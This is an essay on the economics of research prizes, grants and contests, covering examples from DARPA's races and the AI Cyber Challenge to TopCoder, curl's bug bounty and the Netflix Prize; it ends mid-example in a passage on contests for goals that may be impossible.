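In *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, Wright (1983) treated the choice among patents, prizes and research contracts as dependent on what the sponsor and the researchers each know. If researchers know better than the sponsor what an invention would be worth, a patent has the advantage that customers determine the reward, though they pay a monopoly price. If the sponsor knows the value but the researchers know the costs, a prize lets the researchers judge whether the attempt is worthwhile. A contract suits a sponsor who knows enough to decide how many researchers should work on the problem, and it can limit duplicated effort.

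Suppose an invention is worth $100,000, and any laboratory can make one attempt for $10,000 with a 20 percent chance of success. The first laboratory's attempt is worth $20,000 on average. The second adds only $16,000, because its success is useless if the first also succeeds. The fourth adds $10,240 and the fifth $8,192, so only four attempts are worth making. But if the sponsor offers a prize of the full $100,000, with a draw among those who succeed, laboratories will keep entering until there are eight, because even then each expects to win about $10,400. The expected benefit exceeds the cost by about $19,000 with four laboratories, but by only about $3,200 with eight.

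A sponsor who knows these numbers can hire four laboratories, or can cut the prize to $70,000 so that a fifth laboratory would lose money by entering. Now suppose that an attempt actually costs $25,000 and only the laboratories know it. No attempt is worth making at that cost. A sponsor who promised to reimburse four laboratories pays $100,000 for a benefit worth $59,000 on average. A sponsor who offered the $70,000 prize gets no entries and loses nothing.

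DARPA's change of method between 2005 and 2007 fits this reasoning quite well. In 2004 it knew what it wanted, since Congress had set a goal that a third of ground combat vehicles should be unmanned by 2015, but it didn't know who could build such vehicles. After two open races it had a good idea of which teams were worth paying. Maurer and Scotchmer (2003), in *Procuring Knowledge*, reached a similar position from historical and modern examples. They argue that no single way of supporting research is best, and that prizes and grants can be compared only for a particular kind of problem.

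Contracts also require supervision. Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, cite an estimate that regulatory oversight consumed about 40 percent of the Pentagon's acquisition budget, and they tested whether a contest could work without it. They used Taylor's model, in which a contestant pays for one attempt at a time and should stop once a result is good enough that another attempt isn't worth its cost. In the laboratory, 103 students paid for random numbers between 0 and 999, and the highest number in each group won the prize. Most students followed some stopping rule, and the winning numbers came close to Taylor's predictions. In longer contests with many competitors, the groups tended to buy more numbers than was efficient. A sponsor would therefore have to watch the length of the contest and the number of entrants, but not each firm's accounts. The students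 had an easier task than researchers, because they knew the odds of every attempt.

### What the winner gets to build

A sponsor that plans to use an invention can offer a production contract as well as cash. Fullerton and colleagues mention the Air Force's 1991 competition between prototype fighter aircraft, which Lockheed won with the F-22. Lockheed's reward was the production contract, then estimated to be worth more than $90 billion. DARPA's three races paid out $5.5 million in prizes, and DARPA did not promise any team an order for vehicles.

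Che and colleagues prefer to reward the innovator with a contract rather than cash because the buyer has to pay somebody to carry out the idea anyway, and favouring the innovator can turn part of that spending into a reward for research. The drawback is that another firm might have done the job more cheaply. In their model, the buyer favours the innovator only when the idea's value exceeds a threshold. Below that threshold, the buyer makes the contract harder for the innovator to win than for an outsider. The buyer adds cash only when the idea is valuable enough. A government that wants basic research, or software that anyone may copy, often has no production contract to give and has to rely on cash or prestige.

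### Who can afford to enter

A prize pays only after the work is done, so contestants have to find the money themselves. Suppose a vehicle costs $200,000 to build and has a one-in-ten chance of winning $2 million. The expected prize just covers the cost. A bank that financed the vehicle and could collect only from the prize would be repaid one time in ten, so it would have to claim the whole $2 million to break even. The team therefore needs savings or a sponsor, and it must be able to bear a nine-in-ten chance of losing everything it put in. Unlike a graduate student, a large company can spread that risk over many projects.

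Grants remove this obstacle, which is one reason funders such as the UK's Alignment Project use them for AI safety research. But the funder then has to choose people before seeing any results, and it tends to choose those with a track record. The fourth vehicle to complete the 2005 course came from Gray Team, a group from an insurance company in Metairie, Louisiana, with no background in robotics. Few grant panels would have funded them. However, outsiders who do well in prize contests may, like Gray Team, have money behind them.

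### Grants are contests too

Grant applicants also compete, but their effort goes into writing proposals. The lottery contest table in the first section applies directly to them. If ten identical researchers apply for one $100,000 grant, together they spend $90,000 worth of time on their applications. In a prize contest, that time would at least have gone into research.

Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom modelled this more realistically in a 2019 paper in *PLOS Biology*. Each scientist has an idea and decides how strong a proposal to write. Stronger proposals take more time, but a scientist with a better idea needs less time to write one of a given strength. The funder can't see the value of the ideas, so it ranks the proposals and funds the top share. Better ideas tend to win because the scientists who have them find it worthwhile to write stronger proposals, but everyone has to keep improving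 their proposal to stay ahead of slightly weaker competitors. When the funder can support only a few proposals, the time spent writing them all can be worth about as much as the funded research. If scientists also want grants for promotion or prestige, they put even more effort into proposals, and the programme can leave science worse off than if it had not existed.

The size of the loss depends on assumptions about how the effort of writing proposals rises, and on how much of that effort is wasted. Planning an experiment carefully is useful even if the grant is refused, but repeatedly polishing the proposal for a review panel is probably waste.

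Gross and Bergstrom suggest partial lotteries, in which the funder draws winners at random from all the proposals that pass a quality standard. Improving a proposal beyond that standard doesn't raise its chances. In the lottery contest, if the funder flips a coin to decide whether to award the $100,000 grant by the usual competition or by a draw among all ten applicants, each dollar spent on a proposal adds half as much to its chance of winning, and total spending on proposals falls from $90,000 to $45,000. However, more of the weaker proposals win. The funder could also give money to researchers on the basis of their past work, which spares them from writing proposals but favours established researchers.

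The British Academy draws lots among acceptable proposals for some of its grants, and the Swiss National Science Foundation may do so to separate proposals right at its funding line. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) gives a different justification for these schemes, that they can increase applicants' total effort. Suppose a funder has a $100,000 grant for one applicant in five, and all applicants are equally able. If it draws lots among everyone who meets a standard that costs $20,000 to reach, everyone can afford to try, since a one-in-five chance of $100,000 is worth $20,000. If it raises the standard to one that costs $50,000, only two in five will try, and half of them will win. The applicants spend the same total in both cases. But each improvement normally costs more than the last, so the same money buys more improvement in total when it is spread over many applicants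 than when a few spend it all.

This works if the funder can observe quality fairly accurately. Valvassori Bolgè finds that a funder whose judgments are noisy should fund the highest-ranked applicants instead. The standard for entering the draw should be low if the funder regards applicants' effort as waste, as Gross and Bergstrom mostly do, and high if the funder values that effort for its own sake.

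### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA kept using the races as a model. DARPA (2014) cited them as the precedent for its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which automatic systems had to find and repair software flaws without human help. Its Subterranean Challenge, for robots that explore tunnels and caves, included both DARPA-funded and self-funded teams, as the 2007 race had. Only the self-funded teams could win cash in the early rounds, which gave them a reason to enter against better-financed rivals.

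The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, combined advance payments with prizes at two stages. Teams built systems that used AI models to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. The organisers had planted many of the flaws. Seven small businesses received up to $1 million each based on their proposals, and other teams could enter through an open track at their own expense. About 40 teams took part in the semi-final in August 2024.

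| Stage | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Small-business track | Seven companies, chosen by proposal | $7 million |
| Semi-final, 2024 | Top seven teams, $2 million each | $14 million |
| Final, 2025 | Top three teams: $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | $8.5 million |

Less than a third of the $29.5 million depended on the final. The semi-final prizes worked much like grants because they gave each finalist $2 million before the last year of work, but DARPA awarded them for measured performance instead of promises. A team from the open track still had to fund its own work until the semi-final, though reaching it cost far less than building a driverless car.

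Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, won the final after entering through the open track. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, was one of the seven funded small businesses. Together, the finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA had the finalists release their systems as open-source software, so the public got the losing entries as well. The result is no better evidence than the 2007 race of whether advance money helps, since DARPA again chose whom to fund. But it suggests that an open track can bring in a winner that a small-business programme could not have funded.

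### The AI Grand Challenges Act

Some members of Congress want to extend prizes to AI research in general. The U.S. Senate's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), sponsored by Cory Booker, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich, would have the National Science Foundation run prize competitions for "specific, well-defined, and measurable" challenges in sixteen categories, including one that covers AI safety and interpretability. FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI* describes the bill as a second attempt. Each winner would get at least $1 million, and the bill requires a competition on the deadliest cancers with a prize of at least $10 million. The foundation would have to publish the targets and the method of checking them beforehand, whereas the commissioners of longitude never did this for their practicability requirement.

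Under the bill, teams would receive almost all their money after they produce results. The bill allows competitions with several stages, so the foundation could copy the AI Cyber Challenge's semi-final, but it does not provide for development money and appropriates nothing for the prizes themselves. The foundation could ask other agencies, companies and charities to contribute. The $1 million minimum also seems to rule out small cash prizes for partial progress, which help poorer teams stay in a contest.

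Neither version of the bill has left committee. AIP's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, a tracking page for the Senate version, lists only one action, the bill's introduction on 9 February 2026. The companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), was introduced the same day and went to the House Science Committee, which took up ten other AI bills in June. In April, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte put a section with the same heading into a much broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026). All of these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by the end of its term on 3 January 2027.

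## TopCoder's programming contests: how many entrants to admit, and who stops trying

An open contest can produce a winner nobody would have chosen in advance, as the AI Cyber Challenge did, but each additional entrant lowers the others' chances of winning. The discouragement effect is the fall in a contestant's effort when rivals are stronger or more numerous. It is hard to measure in races like DARPA's, because a large prize or an interesting problem attracts more entrants and also makes each one work harder. TopCoder, a company that has sold software work through online contests since 2001, varied the number of rivals almost at random.

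### Rooms filled by chance

TopCoder's weekly algorithm contests lasted 75 minutes. Contestants wrote programs to solve three problems, usually worth 250, 500 and 1,000 points. The longer a contestant kept a problem open, the fewer points it was worth. Automatic tests then checked whether the program worked. Several hundred people typically registered, and TopCoder split them into virtual rooms of at most 20. Each room was a separate contest with its own ranking and, at about a fifth of events, its own cash prizes. Everyone had a public skill rating, calculated much as chess ratings are, and the screen listed everyone in the room, with colours showing their ratings.

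TopCoder opened the smallest number of rooms that kept each within the limit of 20 people. With 100 entrants it needed five rooms of 20, but with 101 it needed six rooms of 16 or 17, so one extra person could remove three or four rivals from everybody's room. TopCoder then assigned people to rooms at random, and nobody knew before the start how many rivals they would face. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, checked that room size was unrelated to the skills of the people inside. Comparing a room of 17 with a room of 19 is therefore close to an experiment.

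### The case for two entrants

Taylor argued against free entry, reasoning that each researcher tries less hard as the number of entrants grows. In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, Fullerton and McAfee (1996) proved that under fairly general conditions a contest costs least with two entrants.

In their model, each entrant pays a fixed setup cost and then buys as many draws as it likes. Each draw is one research attempt of uncertain quality. As in the lottery contest, an entrant's chance of winning is its share of all the draws. The sponsor auctions the right to enter, and firms bid what they expect to gain from taking part. Suppose a draw costs $1,000, setup costs $20,000, and the sponsor wants 100 draws in total.

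| | Two entrants | Ten entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Prize needed to get 100 draws | $200,000 | $111,111 |
| Draws by each entrant | 50 | 10 |
| Each entrant's expected gain after all costs | $30,000 | −$18,889 |
| Entry fees to the sponsor | $60,000 | −$188,889 |
| Sponsor's net cost | $140,000 | $300,000 |

With two entrants, each expects $100,000 from the prize and spends $70,000, so it will pay $30,000 to enter. With ten, a smaller prize produces the same 100 draws, but no entrant can recover its fixed cost, so the sponsor has to pay each of them $18,889 to take part. The sponsor's net cost is $160,000 higher with ten entrants, which is exactly the fixed costs of the eight extra entrants, and it gets no additional draws.

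If setting up cost nothing, the sponsor would pay $100,000 regardless of how many of these identical firms it admitted. The argument for limiting entry is therefore much stronger for a driverless-vehicle contest than for one that requires only a laptop and 75 minutes. Fullerton and McAfee extend the argument to firms with different costs, provided that the ratio of the highest cost to the average cost doesn't fall as more firms enter.

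Choosing the right two firms is harder. An ordinary auction can admit the wrong ones, because a very efficient firm that only just gets in must face even more efficient rivals, so it may bid no more than a mediocre firm would.

Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, found that Taylor had left out a term when he worked out how contestants respond to an extra rival. More rivals make each contestant less likely to win, which discourages effort. But they also make a middling result less likely to win, which gives a contestant a reason to reject it and try again. The second effect can be larger when attempts take little effort and are limited in number.

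Take a prize of $100,000 and let each contestant make at most two draws, at $1,000 each, and submit the better one. Solving Ozdenoren and Erkurt's equation for this case gives the standard at which a contestant stops after the first draw:

| Contestants | Stop if the first draw is in the top |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10.3% |
| 3 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 4.2% |
| 60 | 33% |

Going from two contestants to ten makes everyone hold out for a better result. Korpeoglu (2015) had described a similar effect in another model, where more participants raise the expected quality of the runner-up, so anyone who wants to win has to work harder. With sixty contestants, however, the chance of winning is so small that many won't spend another $1,000 to try again, even if their first result is poor.

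Taylor's conclusion does hold when contestants can draw as often as they like. At the same prices, two contestants would each hold out for a draw in the top 2 percent and make 50 draws on average, while ten would each settle for the top 10 percent and make ten draws on average. Total spending equals the prize in both cases, but the winning draw is better with two contestants, lying on average within the top 0.67 percent rather than the top 0.91 percent.

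How the number of rivals affects effort also depends on how luck is distributed. In Lazear and Rosen's tournament, extra effort affects who wins only in a near tie, and with many rivals the tie has to be with the luckiest of them. Ryvkin and Drugov (2019), in *The shape of luck and competition in tournaments*, showed that some distribution of luck can reverse any prediction about how numbers affect effort. If all amounts of luck within a range are equally likely, each contestant's effort doesn't depend on the number of rivals. If luck has a heavy tail, so that a few contestants are extremely lucky, even total effort can fall as the field grows. List and colleagues (2014), in *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, found that effort rises with the number of contestants when good draws are common and falls when they are rare. Their laboratory and field experiments agreed well with this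 prediction.

### The case for many

Sponsors mostly ignore the advice to admit two entrants. In 2000 the Canadian mining company Goldcorp offered $500,000 for help finding gold in a poorly performing mine in Ontario. More than 1,400 people took part, and the contest led to 44 productive new targets.

Terwiesch and Xu explain why admitting many entrants can be sensible. A research department would rather have 100 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 101 good ideas, because it needs only the best. A sales manager would want 101 good salespeople instead, because the firm keeps everyone's revenue. When only the best entry matters to a sponsor, the benefit of many entrants searching in parallel can outweigh the loss of effort.

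They distinguish three kinds of project by what decides the quality of an entry. In an expertise-based project, such as adapting a known chemical process to a new factory, quality depends on the solver's knowledge and care. In an ideation project, such as designing a child-proof medicine container, it also depends on the sponsor's taste, which solvers can't predict. In a trial-and-error project, solvers can't tell how well an attempt will work until they try it. In the last two kinds, entries differ partly by chance, so more entries make an exceptional one more likely.

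A rough calculation shows how much this depends on uncertainty. If the quality of entries follows a bell curve, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above it. Suppose that going from two entrants to ten makes everyone try less hard, so that every entry loses 10 points. On a routine problem where entries have a standard deviation of 5 points, having eight more entrants to choose from adds back only about 5 points, so the sponsor gets a worse winner. If the problem is open-ended and the standard deviation is 20, it adds about 19 points, which more than makes up for the lost effort.

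Terwiesch and Xu also find that the sponsor can recover some of the lost effort by paying more for a better solution instead of offering a fixed award. But this gives the sponsor a reason to understate a solution's quality, a problem Taylor's fixed prize was meant to remove.

### What happened in the rooms

TopCoder set the same problem in several rooms at once, so researchers could compare how groups of different sizes did on it. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analysed 9,661 such contests on 645 problems. They measured a problem's uncertainty by the number of fields of knowledge it drew on, because a problem that combines several fields is less likely than a single-field problem to have an established method of solution.

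Adding rivals lowered scores throughout the distribution, as Taylor would have expected, but the best score fell less than the rest, as expected from parallel search. The loss of effort and the benefit of parallel search were similar in size, so the net effect on the best score depended on the kind of problem. On single-field problems the loss of effort was larger, while on problems that combined several fields the best score rose with the number of rivals. Uncertainty also reduced the discouragement, perhaps because contestants who can't tell who will win have less reason to give up.

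The 2015 study examined which contestants try less when they face more rivals. It covers 2,775 contestants in 755 rooms with cash prizes, all in TopCoder's upper division, from 2005 to 2007. The predictions come from a model by Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela in which contestants differ in skill and know only their own. In the model, a weak contestant has almost no chance anyway, so another rival changes little. A middling contestant is already competing against many similar people for a small expected gain, and one more of them makes effort less worthwhile. A very strong contestant usually wins comfortably and can work a bit harder to stay ahead of a larger field.

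When Boudreau and colleagues compared rooms of 17 entrants with rooms of 19, they found that the least skilled didn't respond to the added competition, people in the middle scored lower, and the most skilled scored higher. Only about 5 percent of the observations were at skill levels where scores rose. That is one person in a room of 20, so the average score can fall while the likely winner's score improves.

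The authors then fitted the model to the data and simulated rooms of different sizes:

| Going from 14 contestants to 25 | Change in average score | Change in top score |
|---|---|---|
| Same prizes in each room | −41 | +386 |
| Prizes raised in proportion to room size | +113 | +1,096 |

The average score in the data was 271, so a drop of 41 is about 15 percent. Larger rooms mean fewer rooms and fewer prizes, and the second row shows what TopCoder could do with the money it saves. These figures are much less reliable than the comparison of 17 with 19. The data contain no room with fewer than 15 people or more than 20, and the top score is a prediction for the most skilled contestant, a skill level with few observations. A gain of 1,096 is especially hard to take literally because a perfect score was usually no more than 1,750.

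Cash was not the contestants' main motive. Prize winners received $110 on average, and only the top two in each room won money. According to the fitted model, contestants would have scored about 138 points without any reward for their rank, and the largest single step in how much they valued a place came at tenth. A good rating also impressed other programmers and employers, including Google and NASA. A contest that gives only cash and publishes only the winner's name might discourage mid-ranked entrants more than TopCoder did.

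TopCoder also combined open entry with small contests. Anyone could join, but a rating threshold kept weaker and untested contestants in a separate division, and a limit of 20 entrants kept each contest small however many people took part in the event. Boudreau and colleagues see little disadvantage in open membership under these rules. A sponsor with one problem and one prize can't fully copy them, but it can run heats and let only the winners compete for the main prize.

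### When one rival is much better

The models suggest that a single dominant rival can discourage others as much as a crowd can. In the two-person lottery contest for $100,000, a rival who can do the same work at half the cost makes the weaker contestant cut its spending modestly, from $25,000 to about $22,200. If the rival can do the work at a fifth of the cost, the weaker contestant spends only about $13,900 and wins one time in six.

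The best-known evidence comes from golf. Jennifer Brown's *Quitters Never Win* (2011) compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, who dominated the sport in the years she studied. When Woods played, skilled golfers took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and about 0.8 more over the whole tournament. The effect was larger when he was playing well. Brown found no sign that media attention or riskier play explained the difference, and concluded that golfers tried less hard when first place seemed out of reach.

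An effect of 0.8 strokes is small beside a four-round total of about 280. It is also hard to isolate, because Woods chose which tournaments to enter and favoured prestigious ones, often on difficult courses. Robert Connolly and Richard Rendleman re-examined Brown's evidence in 2014, objected to her statistical method and, after changing it, found no reliable superstar effect. Boudreau and colleagues cite a second study, by Tanaka and Ishino in 2012, that also reports worse performance against superstars, but it too is about sport, not research.

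People choosing among online contests can avoid strong rivals by entering a different one, whereas golfers who have travelled to a tournament will probably play it out whoever else is there. In *Money, Glory and Cheap Talk*, Archak studied TopCoder's longer software-development contests, where people could see who had already registered for a project before choosing it. Highly rated contestants tended to register early. Registering didn't oblige them to submit work, but it kept other people away and left them with an easier contest.

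The evidence that a star deters others from entering is therefore more convincing than the evidence that those who do enter try less hard. The TopCoder rooms are better evidence that the number of rivals affects effort, because chance determined how many rivals each contestant faced, but the effect of one exceptional rival is a different question.

This matters to the organiser of a shared task when a leading AI laboratory enters with far more computing power than anyone else. The laboratory's entry probably helps an organiser who wants only the best result, particularly if one or two other teams are close enough to respond by working harder. It may hurt an organiser who wants many groups to learn the subject, because university teams can move to a task where they have a chance. A separate ranking for teams below a computing limit would help, as TopCoder's divisions did. If the main danger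 is that the laboratory's name deters others, asking it to keep its entry confidential until registration closes would also help.

### When entry costs almost nothing

AI models have made contest entries much easier to produce. *When Everyone Can Submit* reports sharp rises in the number of competitors after the arrival of ChatGPT, in a series of Kaggle contests for data scientists and on Freelancer, a site where clients run contests for design and other work. In Fullerton and McAfee's model, extra entrants waste little if their fixed costs are low, but the sponsor still has to examine their entries. If checking an entry costs $100, checking a thousand costs $100,000, regardless of how much work went into them.

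The 2026 paper proposes a shortlist. The sponsor ranks everyone who registers by ability, admits the top few, and announces the ability of the best person it turned away. Those admitted then know that every rival is at least that good. In a very large field with a single prize, and with costs in proportion to performance, the best performance depends only on the size of the shortlist:

| Number admitted | Best performance, compared with admitting everyone |
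|---|---|
| 2 | 33% higher |
| 3 | 20% higher |
| 5 | 11% higher |
| 10 | 5% higher |

The size of the shortlist does not change total performance, because those admitted work harder by exactly enough to make up for those left out. It did affect total effort in the same group's 2025 model, where the sponsor did not reveal the cut-off. According to the 2026 paper, models of that kind often lack a guaranteed equilibrium, so its results are the safer guide.

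The sponsor doesn't need perfect information about ability. In simulations where noise made up 40 percent of each ability estimate, a two-person shortlist still produced a better best performance than open entry. However, the model leaves out parallel search. Its contestants choose a level of performance and always achieve it, so the sponsor never needs a second approach in case the first fails. For an unsolved problem, a shortlist of two could easily exclude the only person with the right idea. Selecting entrants by past ratings also disadvantages newcomers, such as the insurance company's team that completed DARPA's desert course.

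However, a thousand AI-written entries may contain far fewer than a thousand independent ideas. If most contestants give the same problem to the same few models, their entries will share strengths and mistakes. In the bell-curve example, a correlation of 0.75 between entries halves the advantage of the best of ten over the average, from 1.54 standard deviations to 0.77, but the sponsor would still have to check all ten.

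curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, shows what can happen to an open prize when entries become easy to produce. From 2019 the project had a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine security flaws. This was a threshold prize with unlimited entry, and the project's small security team had to investigate every report. The programme paid more than $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed flaws.

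In 2025 the team received many plausible, AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that the share of reports that were genuine fell below 5 percent that year, from more than 15 percent previously. If a report takes two hours to check, the team's work for each genuine flaw rises from about 13 hours to at least 40. Stenberg ended the bounty at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send in poorly researched reports.

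In 2025 Stenberg praised the researcher Joshua Rogers, whose AI-assisted reports led to dozens of fixes in curl. But someone who hadn't checked a report could submit it as easily as someone who had, and lost nothing if it was wrong.

An entry fee would separate the two kinds of reporter, and Stenberg had considered one. With a $1,000 bounty and a $50 deposit that the project returns only for genuine flaws, a reporter with a 1 percent chance of being right expects to lose about $40, while one with an even chance expects to gain $475. But even a modest deposit would put off some honest volunteers, especially in poor countries, and a free-software project depends on volunteers for much more than security reports.

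## The Netflix Prize and the ARC Prize: one large prize or several smaller ones

After deciding who may enter, a sponsor must decide how to divide the money. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, put nearly all of its prize money into a single award and added small yearly ones for progress. The ARC Prize, an annual contest for AI systems that solve puzzles, began in 2024 with a large prize that nobody won, and in 2026 paid out nearly $1 million in smaller ones. Contest theory usually favours a single prize, but the advice can change when extra work gets much harder, when luck is very uneven, or when the goal may be impossible.

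### A million dollars for ten percent

In October 2006 Netflix published about 100 million customer ratings of films and offered $1 million for a program that predicted ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own, Cinematch. Netflix measured accuracy by root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical gap between the predicted and actual number of stars. Cinematch's error was about 0.95 stars, so a winner had to reduce the error to about 0.857 on a hidden test set.

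Nobody knew whether a 10 percent improvement was possible. For each year that the $1 million went unclaimed, Netflix promised a $50,000 progress prize to the leading team if it had beaten the previous best by at least 1 percent. Winners had to license their method to Netflix and publish a description of it, so rivals could start the next year from the leader's methods. Once a team reached 10 percent, the contest changed from a race to meet a standard into a tournament, in which everyone else had 30 days to do better.

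Three researchers at AT&T won the 2007 progress prize with an improvement of 8.43 percent. They teamed up with an Austrian team and won the 2008 prize with 9.44 percent. In June 2009 they added two engineers from Quebec and passed 10 percent under the name BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, which triggered the final call. Many of their rivals responded by merging into a team of about 30 people called The Ensemble. The two teams' errors on the hidden test set were identical to four decimal places, the precision the rules used. BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the whole $1 million because it had submitted its entry about 20 minutes earlier.

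The teams merged because averaging different predictions cancels some of their errors. If two equally accurate programs make errors with a correlation of 0.9, averaging their predictions reduces the error by about 2.5 percent. That was a large gain in a contest where the leaders had taken a year to improve by one percentage point. Members of a merged team also accepted a smaller share of the prize in return for a better chance of winning, so contestants were sharing the prize even though the rules paid only one team.

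Netflix never used the winning blend. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, wrote in 2012 that the extra accuracy had not seemed to justify the work of putting it into service. The company did use two of the 107 methods that the AT&T researchers had combined in their 2007 entry. Together, those two had an error of 0.88, about 7.5 percent lower than Cinematch's. Netflix thus got most of what it used in a year when it paid $50,000 in prizes. The last one and a half percentage points of improvement, which decided who won the $1 million, were worth little to the company. The progress prize alone doesn't explain the 2007 results, however, because the teams were also working towards the $1 million.

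### Strong and weak contestants

In *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2001), Moldovanu and Sela asked how a sponsor should split a fixed sum to get the most total effort. They used the model that Boudreau and colleagues later fitted to TopCoder's data, in which each contestant knows only their own skill. They found that the sponsor should offer one prize, whatever the spread of skill, if each further hour of work is as hard for a contestant as the last (linear costs) or easier (concave costs). If each further hour is harder than the last (convex costs), several prizes may do better.

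Take three contestants whose skill is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Someone with a skill of 0.5 pays twice as much for the same work as someone with a skill of 1. A contestant with skill *v* beats any one rival with probability *v*, and so comes first with probability *v*² and second with probability 2*v*(1 − *v*). With linear costs, a first prize of *W*₁ and a second prize of *W*₂, the equilibrium is

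work done = (2/3)*v*³ · *W*₁ + (*v*² − (4/3)*v*³) · *W*₂.

The sponsor has $100,000. The table values work at what it would cost the most skilled contestant.

| Skill | One prize of $100,000 | Two prizes of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $1,042 | $2,604 |
| 0.50 | $8,333 | $8,333 |
| 0.75 | $28,125 | $14,063 |
| 1.00 | $66,667 | $16,667 |
| Average over all skills | $16,667 | $8,333 |

With two equal prizes, a strong contestant works less because he only has to avoid coming last. A weak contestant, who had little hope of first place, now has a fair chance of second and works harder. But strong contestants contribute most of the effort, so average effort falls by half.

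Convex costs, where each extra hour of work is harder to give than the last, weaken this argument. When the first prize shrinks, a strong contestant who already works nights and weekends gives up only a few of the hardest hours, while the second prize leads everyone else to add hours that are still easy for them. In this example, though, a second prize raises total effort only if doubling the work costs more than eight times as much. That might be true of a hobbyist with a full-time job, but a company that can hire another programmer has costs much closer to linear.

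*Optimal Prize Design in Parallel Rank-order Contests* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the linear-cost model to sponsors competing for contestants, who must each choose one contest. A sponsor who wants effort should still offer a single prize, whatever the other sponsors do. A sponsor who wants as many sufficiently skilled people as possible to take part should instead pay equal prizes to the top few.

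### When luck is very uneven

In Moldovanu and Sela's model, contestants differ in skill and luck plays no part. Drugov and Ryvkin (2018), in *Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails*, instead assume that everyone is equally skilled and luck decides the ranking. As in Lazear and Rosen's tournament, extra effort matters only in near ties, so incentives depend on how close together contestants of neighbouring rank finish. When luck follows a bell curve, the leaders finish fairly close together, so a first prize motivates everyone. But when luck has a heavy tail, the leader is usually so far ahead that a little more work would not have changed who won. Prize money then motivates more effort if it goes to lower ranks, where contestants finish closer together.

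The exact condition concerns what statisticians call the failure rate. Among contestants whose luck is at least a certain amount, it measures how many have barely more than that. If the rate rises with the amount, one prize is best. If it falls, Drugov and Ryvkin prove that the sponsor gets the most effort by paying the same sum to everyone except whoever finishes last. For ten contestants, their formula gives these incentives to do a little more work:

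| How luck is distributed | Nine equal prizes compared with one prize |
|---|---|
| All amounts within a range equally likely | One-ninth as strong |
| Exponential (constant failure rate) | Equally strong |
| Power law in which twice the luck is four times as rare | 2.3 times as strong |

An open contest couldn't pay everyone except the last-place entrant, because people would enter for the money and submit anything. The model avoids this problem by fixing the number of contestants. A more practical lesson from the model is to look at the gaps between the top entries. The top two teams in the Netflix Prize tied to four decimal places, and a first prize is most effective when a contest is that close. In the 2025 ARC Prize, the five best scores were 24.0, 16.5, 12.6, 6.7 and 6.5 percent. That looks more like the heavy-tailed case, though five scores are too few to tell whether luck or skill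 produced the gaps.

### Experiments on dividing the prize

Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, tested a more radical division, in which every contestant gets a share of the prize in proportion to their performance. Students at Purdue University had five minutes to add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could. In the winner-take-all version, the best of four won $20. In the proportional version, the four divided the $20 according to their shares of the correct answers. Before each round, 69 of the students chose between entering the contest and taking a flat 40 cents per correct answer. They first saw how many sums their three opponents, students from previous sessions, had solved for the flat rate. Using recorded scores let the researchers vary the strength of the opposition.

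A student who expects to solve 8 sums against three rivals who each solve 12 would earn $3.20 at the flat rate, almost certainly nothing in the winner-take-all contest, and $3.64 in the proportional one. The students' behavior was largely in line with these payoffs. More of them entered the proportional contest than the winner-take-all one, and total achievement was higher. The gain came from weaker students whom a strong opponent would have deterred from entering a winner-take-all contest. Stronger students performed about as well in both.

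Adding up numbers suits proportional pay because two students who each solve ten sums have done as much as one who solves twenty. But two programs that each improve predictions by 5 percent can't replace one that improves them by 10 percent. Proportional pay can also be expensive when early progress is easy. At $100,000 per percentage point, Netflix would have owed $843,000 after the first year.

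Cason and colleagues also cite two laboratory tests of Moldovanu and Sela's theory. In a maze-solving contest run by Freeman and Gelber, groups competing for several prizes solved more mazes in total than groups competing for one. Müller and Schotter found general support for the theory but saw weak contestants drop out much more often than it predicts. These extra dropouts make the case for several prizes stronger than the theory suggests, at least for sponsors who want everyone to keep working.

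### A goal that may be impossible

Google offered a $20 million grand prize to the first private team to land a robot on the Moon, and the contest ended in 2018 without a winner. Teams in such a contest don't know whether the goal is achievable in the time allowed, but they can learn from each other. If capable rivals have tried for years without success, the goal is probably harder than it looked. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, studied what a sponsor should reveal in this situation and how it should divide the prize.

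Suppose two teams compete for $100,000 over two months, and each month of work costs a team $9,000. The goal has a 50 percent chance of being possible. If it is, each team has a 50 percent chance of succeeding in each month it works. The sponsor needs only one success.

In a public winner-take-all contest, the sponsor announces any success at once and pays the first team to succeed, splitting the money if both succeed in the same month. Both teams work in the first month, when each team's expected prize from working is $18,750. If both fail, the probability that the goal is possible falls from 50 to 20 percent. If it is possible, each team has an even chance of success in the second month, and a team that succeeds then wins $75,000 on average because its rival may succeed too. The expected prize is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 × $75,000 = $7,500, which is less than the $9,000 cost, so both teams give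 up.

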